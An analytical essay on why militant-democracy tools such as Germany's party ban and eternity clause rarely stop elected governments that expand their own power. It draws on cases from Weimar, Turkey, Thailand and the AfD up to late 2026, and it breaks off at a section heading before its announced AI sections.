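# Why militant democracy fails against governments that expand their own power, and what AI changes

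## What militant democracy and executive aggrandizement are

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict political rights in advance to stop those who would abolish it. Its two best-known tools are the party ban and the eternity clause. A party ban is a legal decision that dissolves a party or bars it from elections because it threatens democracy. An eternity clause is a constitutional provision that no amendment may remove or alter. Germany's 1949 constitution allows party bans and contains an eternity clause.

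Executive aggrandizement occurs when an elected government gradually weakens the checks on executive power, usually through legal channels. The constitutional lawyer Khaitan treats Hungary, Poland and Turkey as the model cases in *Executive aggrandizement in established democracies*. Critics of militant democracy say its tools fit the danger of the 1930s, when extremist parties were trying to get into government, but do not address the danger of elected governments dismantling the checks on themselves.

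### Loewenstein's proposal

The German lawyer Karl Loewenstein coined the term "militant democracy" in 1937, in two articles for an American political science journal. He came from an assimilated Jewish family and had fled Nazi Germany (Caruso and Stambulski, *From Militant Democracy to Militant Constitutionalism*, 2026). He counted only eleven European countries that still had constitutional government, or twelve if Estonia, a borderline case, was included.

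In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), Loewenstein argued that fascism was a technique for winning and keeping power, with hardly any ideas behind it, and that it could succeed only in a democracy. A fascist movement would present itself as an ordinary party, claim the same freedom of speech, press and assembly as everyone else, and use the seats it won to bring parliament to a standstill. It would also build a uniformed militia, at first to keep order at its own meetings, but the militia would frighten opponents and might one day compete with the army. Most of this could pass as legal until the final seizure of power, so a democracy that felt bound to treat all parties alike would have no grounds to stop it.

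He pointed to Germany's Weimar Republic (1919–1933) as a warning. Its parliament passed a law to protect the republic after assassins killed the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in 1922, but Bavaria openly defied the law and the courts weakened it. A national ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months in 1932. Hitler then became chancellor by lawful appointment. Weimar did have some defences. Several German states banned the Nazi party in 1922, and a nationwide ban followed its failed putsch of 1923, according to the lecture *Self-protection mechanisms of the Basic Law* (Katholische Akademie in Bayern, 2024). But the authorities applied such bans unevenly, and a party that Prussia had outlawed could move its work to Bavaria.

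Loewenstein wanted democracies to fight back with legislation, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". He expected the objection that laws cannot suppress an idea. Germany had outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, yet the Social Democrats came back. He answered that fascism, unlike socialism, was only a technique and not an idea, and that a state that recognises a technique can outlaw each part of it.

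European democracies had already begun to do so. Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, sorted their laws into fourteen groups:

1. Criminal law against treason and armed rebellion, with martial law in reserve.
2. Bans on subversive parties and movements, sometimes with confiscation of their property. Banned parties often reappeared under new names.
3. Bans on political uniforms, badges and flags.
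4. Bans on party militias and on military training outside the state's control.
5. Controls on firearms and other weapons.
6. Rules against the abuse of parliament. Czechoslovakia stripped members of subversive parties of their seats, and Belgium outlawed resignations staged to force a by-election.
7. Bans on incitement against people because of their race, religion or political attitude.
8. Limits on assembly, to stop gangs from wrecking opponents' meetings and marchers from provoking hostile districts.
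9. Limits on speech and the press, covering false rumours and attacks on democratic institutions and their leaders.
10. Bans on glorifying political criminals, which only Czechoslovakia and Finland had.
11. Protection of the armed forces from subversive propaganda.
12. Limits on the party activity of public officials, in some countries including teachers and judges.
13. A specially trained political police.
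14. Measures against foreign propaganda, foreign agitators and espionage.

Loewenstein thought the party ban was the most comprehensive and effective of these, and it is the one that later writers remember. The eleventh and twelfth groups rest on a different assumption, that whoever wants to take over a state needs a great many people to go along with it. Loewenstein wrote that an armed rebellion is hopeless so long as the army and police stay loyal to the lawful government, and that the best statutes are useless if the officials who enforce them are disloyal. The assumption becomes less safe once machines can do part of the work of soldiers and officials.

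Loewenstein's programme relies on emergency powers throughout. Where obstruction blocked ordinary legislation, he wanted governments to act under enabling laws, which let a cabinet rule by decree. He counted Estonia among the successes. A movement there that he likened to the Nazis had campaigned for a powerful presidency, and in March 1934 President Konstantin Päts used the office's new powers to outlaw the movement. Loewenstein acknowledged that Estonia had since become a one-party state whose president had almost unlimited power, but he believed this was temporary.

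In this scheme, the government defends democracy. In most of the laws Loewenstein surveyed, it also decided which parties to ban, though in some countries the decision could be appealed to a court. Loewenstein knew of a government that had turned against the democracy it was supposed to defend. The Austrian chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, outlawed subversive movements of all kinds in 1933, then crushed the law-abiding Socialists in February 1934 and set up a one-party state.

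### How a party ban and an eternity clause work

The drafters of West Germany's constitution took up Loewenstein's ideas in 1948 and 1949. Article 21(2) of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) declares unconstitutional any parties that, judging by their aims or their adherents' behaviour, "seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order" or to endanger the country's existence. The "free democratic basic order" means the system's core principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

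The German government cannot ban a party by itself. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Proceedings Concerning the Prohibition of Political Parties*, only the Bundestag (the elected chamber of parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber in which the state governments sit) and the federal government may apply to the court for a ban. The court first decides from the written submissions whether the application has any prospect of success, and holds a full hearing if it does. A ban needs the votes of two thirds of the judges on the panel. The court then dissolves the party, forbids anyone to found a substitute for it, and may confiscate its property. When the court banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952, the party's members also lost their seats in parliament and could not be replaced from the party's lists.

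A party can be banned only if it goes beyond spreading anti-constitutional ideas and takes an actively belligerent stance against the democratic order. The Federal Constitutional Court has banned only one other party, the Communists, in 1956. In 2017 it found that the far-right National Democratic Party wanted to abolish the democratic order, but declined to ban it because nothing indicated that the party could succeed. Its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) describes the ban as democracy's "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one".

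Article 79(3), the eternity clause, limits a different activity. Two thirds of the votes in both chambers are ordinarily enough to amend the Basic Law. Under Article 79(3), however, an amendment is inadmissible if it affects any of the following:

- the division of the federation into states
- the participation of those states, in principle, in making federal law
- the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20.

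Article 1 protects human dignity and binds every branch of the state to basic rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state, derives all state authority from the people, and binds the legislature to the constitution and the executive and courts to the law. The protection from amendment covers these two articles but not the eighteen between them. An amendment that violates it is void however large its majority, and the Constitutional Court can strike it down.

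According to the Katholische Akademie in Bayern lecture, the drafters wanted the clause to deny a new regime the appearance of legality, so that it would have to justify itself on its own terms instead of claiming to continue the old constitution. They did not think a clause could stop a revolution. By the time of the lecture, in May 2024, the court had never found that an amendment breached the clause.

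The same lecture warns against treating the two tools as the same. Article 21(2) restricts parties, which belong to society, while Article 79(3), the eternity clause, restricts the state, and in particular the parliamentary majority that amends the constitution. Both count as militant democracy in the wide sense, since both put something beyond the reach of ordinary politics to save democracy, but only the eternity clause applies directly to people who already hold power.

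### What counts as executive aggrandizement

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo gave executive aggrandizement its standard definition in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). It occurs when "elected executives weaken checks on executive power one by one", through institutional changes that make it harder for the opposition to challenge what the executive wants. The same leaders stay in office throughout. For Bermeo, the process is distinctive because each change either goes to some sort of vote or comes as a lawful decree from a freely elected official, so the government can present it as the will of the people.

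Khaitan groups these checks on the executive by who does the checking. Voters can remove the executive at an election. Other state institutions, such as the legislature, the courts, the auditor and the electoral commission, can block or expose what it does. Journalists, academics and civic groups can make it justify its actions in public.

Turkey shows how the steps add up. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and increased its share of the vote in 2007 and 2011. In 2010, a referendum approved about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law allowed the justice minister to appoint members of the council that governs the judiciary. Within six months, more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

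A military coup differs from executive aggrandizement because it illegally removes the executive. For example, army officers overthrew Mali's elected government in March 2012.

The self-coup is closer to aggrandizement, since an elected leader carries it out and keeps the power gained. But the leader suspends the constitution outright and takes power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992 when he shut down Congress. A self-coup therefore happens on an identifiable date and is clearly not ordinary lawmaking. Self-coups have become rare. Bermeo counts five in the 1990s, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

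Election fraud falsifies the vote itself, as in Ukraine's presidential run-off of November 2004, which the country's Supreme Court annulled for fraud. Governments pursuing aggrandizement seldom need fraud. More often they make the contest unfair months ahead, by keeping rivals off the ballot or out of the media. Bermeo calls this strategic manipulation and finds that it often occurs alongside aggrandizement.

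A government can be very strong without aggrandizing itself. A Canadian prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can pass most of what the cabinet wants, but the cabinet does not control the courts, the auditor general or the electoral agency, and the government can lose the next election. Khaitan puts Canada and Australia at the opposite extreme from Hungary, possibly because such independent institutions make aggrandizement harder.

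This last boundary is the hard one to draw in practice. Established democracies change their electoral and media laws all the time, as Bermeo points out, and it is hard to prove that any one change has a bad purpose. The institutions under attack may not be especially democratic either. Some of Erdoğan's early measures curbed military and civilian elites with poor democratic records, and even critics saw the measures as partly democratizing. A single law is therefore rarely enough to show whether a government is aggrandizing itself. One has to look at whether successive changes each leave fewer people able to stop the next.

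### The criticism as an argument

Several scholars, including Ginsburg and Huq (2018) in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, have argued that militant democracy misses this kind of threat. An incumbent here is the person or party that holds executive office.

1. Trigger premise: Each tool of militant democracy comes into play only against a certain kind of actor, or in response to a certain kind of act.
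2. Incumbent premise: Incumbents who expand their own power are rarely actors of that kind, and rarely commit acts of that kind.
3. Conclusion: The tools therefore mostly miss incumbents who expand their own power.

The two German tools have different triggers. A party ban applies to a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the democratic order, while the eternity clause applies to a formal amendment that touches a protected principle. The eternity clause binds the amending majority by design, so a critic cannot argue that it is meant for someone other than the people in power. The critic must instead argue that incumbents get what they want without passing a forbidden amendment.

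The argument's claims are qualified with "rarely" and "mostly", so they would be refuted if governing parties regularly lost their cases in court, but not by a single loss.

The incumbent premise needs the most evidence. The next section examines its first half, whether parties in government ever fit the description in a ban, and the section on eternity clauses examines its second half, whether their acts ever violate such a clause. Between these, the report discusses a problem that the numbered argument leaves out. Even when a tool's conditions are met, someone must be willing to use it, and an incumbent may control the people who decide. Militant constitutionalism tests the trigger premise. The term refers to the rules and judicial practices meant to contain officeholders after they have won power, such as a term limit that applies to every president regardless of belief. The sections on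 AI then test both premises on a newer case, in which a government gains power by buying a system or handing a task to a machine, without having to amend anything.

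## Why party bans rarely reach a party in government

Courts have seldom banned a party in government. Bourne and Rijpkema (2022), in *Militant Democracy, Populism, Illiberalism*, say party bans were conceived, at least implicitly, to stop extremist opposition parties from taking over the government. They name one prominent exception, the Refah party, which Turkey's Constitutional Court banned in 1998. Bourne and Fernando Casal Bértoa had earlier mapped party bans in European democracies from 1945 to 2015.

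The constitutional lawyer David Landau had reached a similar view from the other end, by looking at leaders who were already in power. Landau (2013), in *Abusive Constitutionalism*, discussed countries such as Hungary, Egypt and Venezuela, where would-be autocrats reworked the constitution to make themselves hard to dislodge and to disable or pack the courts. He judged the German model of militant democracy either difficult to use against such people or easy for them to avoid. For party bans, that judgment can be broken into four claims:

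1. Proof: A ban requires anti-democratic aims or conduct, and today's incumbents campaign as democrats.
2. Petition: Someone has to apply for the ban, and a governing majority controls most of those who may.
3. Size: A ban on a party with majority support cancels an election result.
4. Remedy: Dissolving a party does not undo its laws or remove its appointees, and its leader may be able to govern without it.

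Any one of these four problems can stop a ban or make it pointless, so a defender of party bans needs an answer to all of them.

### Proof

During the Cold War, groups targeted by bans tended to provide the proof against themselves by openly stating their aims. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, whom Bourne and Rijpkema quote, describes the typical target as an association that "declared its intention to replace democracy with something supposedly better". Populist parties instead claim to be the real democrats. They set the people against an evil or unresponsive elite, and they treat courts and organised opposition as obstacles to what the majority wants. Their policies mostly attack minority rights, pluralism and the rule of law, and seldom elections themselves.

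Ginsburg and Huq cited Geert Wilders in the Netherlands and Marine Le Pen in France, who in 2018 led the second-largest political forces in their countries. Neither called for abolishing democracy, and Ginsburg and Huq thought such skilled politicians could easily word their appeals to avoid breaking hate-speech laws. Wilders had not always managed this, since a Dutch court convicted him in 2016 of insulting a group. But the court imposed no penalty, and his party won the most seats in the 2023 election.

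In *Parties versus Democracy* (2020), Tom Gerald Daly and Brian Christopher Jones focus on parties that fall between the democratic centre and the openly anti-democratic extreme. A court asked to ban such a party will find credible evidence on both sides. Germany has a milder sanction, exclusion from state funding, but it requires proof of the same anti-democratic aims.

The claim about proof is weaker in Germany than it first looks, because Article 21(2) covers behaviour as well as aims and protects more than elections. A party that praises elections can still be found unconstitutional. A government that had packed a court, taken control of the public broadcaster and rewritten the electoral law would have given judges plenty of behaviour to examine. But each of those measures alone could pass for ordinary lawmaking. Judges would have to infer the aim from the whole sequence, which is complete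 only once the party has been in power for years.

### Petition

In Germany, the federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat can each apply for a party ban. If a party holds the chancellorship and a majority in the Bundestag, the federal government will not apply, because its ministers belong to the party. The Bundestag decides by a majority of the votes cast, so the party can vote an application down, and the opposition has no right to file one by itself. That leaves the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit.

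A decision in the Bundesrat takes 35 of its 69 votes. State elections fall on different dates from federal ones, so a party can win the chancellorship while its rivals still govern most of the states. In 2013 the Bundesrat brought the second case against the National Democratic Party alone, without the Bundestag or the federal government.

A governing party can block this route without winning many states outright. Each state casts its votes as a block, and coalition partners usually agree that their state will abstain when they disagree. Since a decision needs 35 votes in favour, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. To be safe, the party would only need to belong to the governing coalitions of states that together hold 35 votes.

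If the party governs in a federal coalition, its partner can also change sides and vote with the opposition for the Bundestag to petition for a ban. The claim about petitions therefore holds in full only for a party whose partners stay loyal or that needs none.

### Size

Bourne and Rijpkema observe that restricting a party's rights becomes harder to justify as more people come to see it as the authentic representative of their interests. Defenders of militant democracy can answer that winning an election entitles a party to govern until the next election but not to abolish that election, so in principle a ban is as justified against a party with 55 percent of the vote as against one with 5 percent. In practice, a ban on the larger party is much harder to carry out, because the police have to enforce it and the party's voters have to put up with it.

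Ginsburg and Huq argue that militant democracy was designed for countries where a small, ideologically extreme group might take power and then curtail majority rule. They say it does not fit a polarized country, where most voters belong to one of two distant camps. A ban there lets one camp restrain the other, so each side has more to fear from losing an election. They prefer institutions that encourage centrist coalitions and give the opposition rights of its own.

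This is a strong argument against banning one of two big parties. It is less convincing for countries with many parties, where a party with a quarter of the vote may threaten courts and minorities while the other three quarters agree on little besides opposing it. Ginsburg and Huq's own example, the 2018 Bavarian state election, is closer to the second case, since populists there won substantial support but remained a minority.

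Since the National Democratic Party judgment of 2017, an applicant for a party ban in Germany must also show that the party has some prospect of reaching its goals. A party may therefore be too weak to ban at first, and a few years later be so popular that no one dares to apply for a ban.

### Remedy

The effect of a ban on a sitting government depends on the system of government. In a parliamentary system such as Germany's, a chancellor needs a majority in parliament. The 1952 ban on the Socialist Reich Party took away its seats, and a ban that did the same to a governing party could bring down the cabinet. A directly elected president has a separate mandate. In November 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil left the party he had been elected with, and he governed for two years without belonging to any party. Dissolving a party would have done little to a president in that position.

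Under either system, the government's statutes remain in force after a ban, and the judges, regulators and election officials it appointed keep their posts. In Poland, for example, the Law and Justice party lost its parliamentary majority in October 2023 and soon afterwards lost the government. The election removed the party from the cabinet at least as thoroughly as a ban would have, but the new government still faced a Constitutional Tribunal full of judges the old majority had chosen, and a president allied with the defeated party who could veto its laws.

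A ban has one advantage over an electoral defeat because it stops the same organisation from competing in the next election. The main reply to the critics starts from this reason to ban a party early.

### The reply that bans should come before office

Defenders of militant democracy such as Müller and the political theorist Benjamin Schupmann think the critics are applying the wrong test. Party bans and candidate disqualifications are meant to be used before the party or candidate takes office. If a party has reached government and started to dismantle the checks on itself, the people who could have applied for a ban waited too long, and their delay is not much evidence about whether such measures work.

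Most of the obstacles shrink or disappear when the party is in opposition. It cannot vote down an application to ban it, banning it does not remove a government's majority, and there are no laws or appointments to undo.

The critics' evidence is also biased. A party that a court bans in time never governs, so anyone who studies only governing parties will see militant democracy's failures but miss its successes. The Socialist Reich Party won 11 percent of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951, and West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned it the following year. The party might have faded anyway, as most small parties do, but if the ban prevented something worse, that success would not appear in a list of backsliding governments.

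It is hard to say how often bans work. Bourne and Rijpkema note that the effects of militant measures have received fairly little study, given how often they are debated in public. Repression may confirm a party's complaints about the establishment and radicalise its members. It may also make clear what conduct democratic politics will not accept, giving the party a reason to moderate. Comparing countries that ban parties with those that do not will not easily separate these effects, because governments tend to consider bans when democracy already looks threatened. If a democracy collapses after a ban, the original threat may have been the cause.

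Even if early bans work, someone has to know which parties to ban. Rijpkema calls this the detection problem, and it is serious because a party's intentions often become visible only in office. Hungary's Fidesz governed from 1998 to 2002, handed over power after losing an election, and belonged to the European People's Party, the main alliance of the European centre-right. Anyone applying for a ban in 2009 would have had to explain away that record. Even in 2010, Fidesz did not campaign on the new constitution that it adopted the following year. In Turkey, Erdoğan's early, partly democratizing measures would have posed the same difficulty for anyone seeking to ban his party.

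Banning parties early could mean banning many harmless ones, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 10 of every 100 populist parties would dismantle democratic checks if they won power. Suppose a court can identify 8 of those 10 in advance, but wrongly condemns a fifth of the other 90. It would ban 26 parties, 18 of them harmless. A more cautious court would ban fewer harmless parties but miss more dangerous ones.

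Real governments may do worse than this imaginary court. Ginsburg and Huq saw little evidence that European governments could be trusted to use militant measures when, and only when, they would be effective. They pointed to France, where the authorities used emergency powers after the Paris attacks to shut down or closely monitor many mosques and Islamic associations.

Parties also change their behaviour when they know they are being watched. Bourne and Rijpkema summarise research by Brandmann, which found that Alternative for Germany presented a more moderate image while under surveillance by the domestic intelligence service. The party then used that image to portray the service as a government weapon against "democratic activists". It had prepared for this well in advance. Surveillance can therefore make the evidence for a ban harder to find.

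The reply therefore works best for parties that reveal their aims early, as an openly neo-Nazi party did in 1951, and does not help much with a party like Fidesz. Many parties fall between these cases. There is some evidence against them, but people disagree about whether it is enough.

### Alternative for Germany

Alternative for Germany (AfD) belongs to that group. As of 6 December 2026, it is legal, and none of the three bodies has applied to ban it. No AfD politician has led a state government yet, but one could within days.

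The dispute over proof is already in the courts. On 2 May 2025 the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, Germany's domestic intelligence service, announced that it had reclassified the AfD from a suspected to a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation. The party sued three days later. On 26 February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne ordered the office not to use or publish the new classification until the court had ruled on the main case (Verwaltungsgericht Köln, *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen*, 2026).

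The judges were sufficiently certain that some people within the AfD were working against the free democratic basic order. They did not think these efforts shaped the party strongly enough to make its overall character hostile to the constitution, as Knauth reported in *Verhandlung über AfD-Einstufung im März* (2026). The hearing in the main case is due to begin on 10 March 2027, and the losing side can appeal.

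A ban does not legally depend on the classification, and the Constitutional Court would apply its own test. Still, the Cologne decision shows how a large party can benefit from being mixed. The intelligence service's case rests on evidence of how the AfD regards minorities. The service says that the prevailing idea in the party is of the German people as a community of descent, and that this idea leads the party to demean whole groups and violate their human dignity. Investigators would find much less evidence against a party that had no such doctrine and simply meant to take over the courts and the electoral authorities.

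In August 2026 at least 1,051 jurists signed an open letter demanding that politicians immediately start proceedings to ban the AfD. n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported the demand under the words "act before it is too late". About a month later, the AfD won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt with 43.8 percent of the vote, up from 20.8 percent in 2021, and took 39 of the 83 seats, according to the preliminary figures in *AfD wins state election in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). The state's intelligence service had classified this branch of the party as confirmed extremist in 2023.

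The AfD is three votes short of a majority in Saxony-Anhalt's state parliament, as Kissmann noted in Deutschlandfunk's *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* (2026). The parliament is due to vote on 8 December on whether the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, becomes premier. There can be up to three rounds, and Kissmann doubted that Siegmund would get the absolute majority needed in the first or second. Until parliament elects someone, the Christian Democrat Sven Schulze and his cabinet remain as caretakers.

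The party has won outside votes before. In October its candidate Tobias Rausch became president of the state parliament with 48 votes, as Fehlmann reported in *Tobias Rausch wird erster AfD-Landtagspräsident in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026). At least nine of those votes must have come from members of other parties. But German parliaments customarily give that post to the largest group, so those members may not support an AfD premier.

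In Saxony-Anhalt, banning the AfD could also give a large majority of seats to parties that won a minority of the vote. If the AfD's members lost their seats without replacement, as the Socialist Reich Party's did, 44 seats would remain. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens, which together won 35.4 percent of the vote, would hold 31 of them.

According to Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the federal defence minister, have proposed a narrower case against the *völkisch*, or ethnic-nationalist, part of the AfD. It would focus on the party's branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. The Constitutional Court can ban an independent part of a party, and such a case would be easier to prove because the applicants would not have to show that the whole party is hostile to the constitution. But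 the ban would target the part of the country where the AfD has the most support.

The AfD cannot currently block an application to ban it, because other parties control all three bodies that may file one. Those parties have still hesitated. Correctiv reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the hurdles "very, very high", and that Markus Söder, who leads the Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister party, warned of making the AfD a martyr. In a May 2026 poll, 47 percent opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one. After the Saxony-Anhalt election, Hendrik Wüst, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, called for a joint federal and state working group to examine the options. The interior ministers discussed the party at their conference in Hamburg in early December but agreed on no further steps, as Knauth reported in *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (2026).

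Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, objects that a case could take several years and still fail. The second case against the National Democratic Party supports him on the time, since it lasted from December 2013 to January 2017. At that pace, a case filed now would end in early 2030, about a year after the next federal election is due. An application to ban a party before it takes office therefore has to be filed several years earlier, when no one can be sure whether it will.

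If Siegmund becomes premier, control of Saxony-Anhalt's interior ministry would matter more than the state's four Bundesrat votes, which are far too few to block an application for a ban. An AfD interior minister could join the interior ministers' conference by spring, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Bei der IMK steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026). That minister would also be in charge of the state intelligence service, which classed the AfD's state branch as extremist and would be expected to help collect evidence for a ban. When a journalist asked the federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, whether the other intelligence services could keep sharing information with Saxony-Anhalt in that case, he replied that they already share only what the recipient needs to know.

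## Who applies the ban, and against whom

A constitutional court usually decides whether to ban a party, once someone entitled to petition it brings a case. In Germany, only elected politicians can petition the court, so a party that wins enough elections can block a case against itself. Turkey and Thailand left the decision to prosecutors, election officials and judges outside the cabinet's control, and governing parties in both countries have been taken to court.

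### Turkey's Welfare Party

Turkey's Welfare Party (Refah) was an Islamist party led by Necmettin Erbakan. It won about 22 percent of the vote in December 1995, more than any other party, and on 28 June 1996 it formed a coalition government with the centre-right True Path Party. On 21 May 1997 the chief prosecutor at the Court of Cassation, one of the country's highest courts, asked the Constitutional Court to dissolve Refah as a "centre" of activities against secularism. This chronology comes from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003).

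Refah was no longer in office when it was banned. It governed for just under one year, during which the prosecutor sued to dissolve it. Erbakan resigned in June 1997 under pressure from the armed forces, and the Constitutional Court dissolved the party on 16 January 1998, after it had spent about seven months in opposition. The army, more than the court, removed Refah from government. Some accounts get this history wrong. Bourne and Rijpkema call Refah the "then governing" party, and Suteu (2024), in *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, writes that it had been in power for two years.

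The prosecutor relied mainly on speeches. In 1991 Erbakan had told Muslims that only Refah could establish the supremacy of the Koran through holy war, and in 1994 he had asked the party's members of parliament whether the change they sought would be peaceful or violent. Erbakan also wanted each religious community to live under its own law. Much of this evidence predated Refah's year in office, and a party like Hungary's Fidesz leaves no comparable record.

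Under the law on parties, however, Refah could count as a "centre" only if courts had convicted its members of crimes, and parliament had repealed the relevant crime in 1991. On 9 January 1998 the Constitutional Court struck down that requirement on its own initiative. It dissolved Refah a week later, by nine votes to two.

The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban, narrowly in 2001 and unanimously in 2003. It held that a state need not wait "until a political party has seized power and begun to take concrete steps" against democracy. The judges cited Refah's 35 percent in the 1996 local elections and a poll forecasting that it could reach 67 percent within about four years. They concluded that Refah had a real chance of governing alone, without the compromises of a coalition. They treated its popularity as a reason for the ban, though critics of party bans see popularity as a reason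 against one. They also justified the ban almost entirely by what Refah might do in a future government rather than by what it had done in the last one, so the best-known ban on an incumbent looks a lot like an early ban.

Refah's politicians regrouped in the Virtue Party, which the Constitutional Court dissolved in 2001. Erdoğan and others from the movement then founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which won the 2002 election. Suteu thinks the courts' narrow idea of Turkish democracy helped the AKP dominate. The electoral system probably mattered more, at least at the start. In 2002 the AKP took about two thirds of the seats with 34 percent of the vote, because parties below 10 percent got no seats.

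### The AKP's escape in 2008

On 14 March 2008 the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to dissolve the AKP, which had won more than 46 percent of the vote the year before. The court ruled on 30 July. Ten of its eleven judges found that the party had become a centre of anti-secular activity, and six voted to dissolve it, one short of the seven needed for a ban. The court instead withdrew half of the party's public funding for a year.

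Six votes would have been enough to dissolve a party before 2001, when parliament raised the threshold to three fifths while preparing for talks on joining the European Union. In 1999 the court had dissolved a liberal Kurdish party by six votes to five, as the constitutional lawyer Can (2021) recounts in *The Motion before Turkey's Constitutional Court to Ban the Pro-Kurdish HDP*.

The case could go ahead because the government controlled neither the prosecutor nor the court. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, examined Turkey's rules on party bans in its *Opinion on the Constitutional and Legal Provisions Relevant to the Prohibition* (2009). The chief prosecutor could start a case at his own discretion, with no political check. The president appointed all the judges but had to choose from candidates put forward by other courts, including military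 ones, and by the Higher Education Council, and parliament had no say. The commission concluded that nobody could have brought such a case against an elected majority party in any other European state.

A court chosen in this way answered mainly to the senior judiciary and other state institutions. The commission suspected that the court did not reflect the range of opinion in Turkish society, because ten of its judges had condemned a party with almost half the vote. Can counts 25 parties that the court banned between its foundation and 2021, fourteen for separatism, four for violating secularism and seven on formal grounds. According to ARTICLE 19's *3rd Party Intervention in the HDP closure case before the Constitutional Court* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in every case it decided about a pro-Kurdish party, mostly because no "pressing social need" justified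 the dissolution.

Turkey's constitution also allows a ban on a party that violates democratic principles or the rule of law, or that seeks to set up a dictatorship. These grounds fit executive aggrandizement much better than secularism does, but Can found that no prosecutor had ever based an application on them. Prosecutors had enough power to threaten a governing party with dissolution, but they used it in cases about headscarves and Kurdish separatism.

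### Thailand's dissolved government

On 2 December 2008, Thailand's nine-member Constitutional Court dissolved the governing People Power Party and two of its coalition partners for electoral fraud. The People Power Party was loyal to Thaksin Shinawatra, a populist prime minister whom the army had overthrown in 2006, and it had come to power through the December 2007 election. The court also banned the three parties' leaders from politics for five years, as PBS News Hour reported in *Thai Court Rules to Disband Governing Party, Dismiss Prime Minister* (2008). The prime minister, Somchai Wongsawat, lost his post after less than three months. The same court had removed his predecessor in September for taking payments to appear on a cooking show.

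Several Thai institutions took part in banning the party. The Election Commission and later the Supreme Court found that one party executive, Yongyuth Tiyapairat, had bribed local administrators to campaign for the party, according to Time. The commission and the attorney general's office recommended dissolution, and the Constitutional Court decided the case. The Independent noted that the law allowed a whole party to be dissolved for fraud by a single executive, so nobody had to prove that the party opposed democracy.

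These bodies did not depend on the cabinet. The senior courts chose five of the Constitutional Court's nine members from among their own judges, under a constitution drafted after the 2006 coup. It is less clear whom these bodies did answer to. The political scientist Duncan McCargo describes a "network monarchy", a loose group that included much of the judiciary and the military, had mixed feelings about democracy and strongly disliked Thaksin. Dixon and Landau cite his account in *Constitutions and Abusive Electoral Regulation* and have little doubt that the court rulings against Thaksin's side harmed Thai democracy.

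Dixon and Landau still find the case difficult, because Thaksin was himself a threat. He had undermined the independence of the Electoral Commission and the Human Rights Commission, a typical form of executive aggrandizement. The court could have checked such a leader, but it acted on vote-buying by one official.

The ruling did change the government, without an election. Protesters who had blockaded Bangkok's two airports for a week went home, and on 15 December parliament elected the opposition leader, Abhisit Vejjajiva, as prime minister. The support of a faction led by Newin Chidchob made this possible, according to the Bangkok Post's *Parliament elects Democrat leader Abhisit as prime minister*. Thaksin's supporters already had a replacement party, Puea Thai, which won the next election in 2011 under his sister Yingluck. The Constitutional Court removed her in May 2014, and the army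 staged another coup that month.

### The guardian's dilemma

A country can dissolve a governing party only if it has a petitioner whom the cabinet cannot stop and judges whom the governing majority did not choose. If someone other than elected politicians appoints these officials, voters cannot easily replace those who abuse their power. But if elected politicians make the appointments, a party that keeps winning elections will in time fill these posts with its own supporters.

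Turkey went from one of these problems to the other in about a decade. The Venice Commission had called it striking that parliament had no role in choosing constitutional judges. The 2010 constitutional amendments gave parliament a role, widened the president's choice of judges and raised the threshold for banning a party to a two-thirds vote of the court. Meral Danış Beştaş, a member of parliament for a pro-Kurdish party, said in POMED's interview *Fundamentally a Political, Not a Legal Case* that the AKP had used its narrow escape from a ban to push for the higher threshold. The reformers were correcting a real fault, since the old court had been powerful and unrepresentative.

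But the new arrangement gave control of the court to whoever kept winning elections. Under constitutional changes made in 2017, the president would appoint twelve of the fifteen judges, and a simple majority in parliament would choose the other three. By June 2021, Erdoğan had appointed eight of the judges and the chief prosecutor. That month, Can wrote that the old secularist dominance of the court had turned into its "mirror opposite".

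Some arrangements make the dilemma less severe. Germany elects its constitutional judges by two-thirds majorities for single twelve-year terms, so a government would need years of very large majorities, or its opponents' cooperation, to capture the court through appointments alone. But ordinary majorities still control the bodies that can petition for a ban.

The Venice Commission thought that a political body should decide whether to start a case, and that only parties that use or advocate violence should face dissolution. Both safeguards would have protected many of the parties that Turkey banned. They would also make a ban useless against executive aggrandizement, because a government that takes over courts by statute needs no violence and can usually stop a political body from suing it.

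The guardian could also be outside the country. Bourne and Rijpkema point out that once a government has captured the state's institutions, scholars look to the European Union and the European Court of Human Rights. The human rights court can protect a party from a bad ban, though often years too late to help it in an election. The court cannot ban a governing party.

### Party bans in the hands of incumbents

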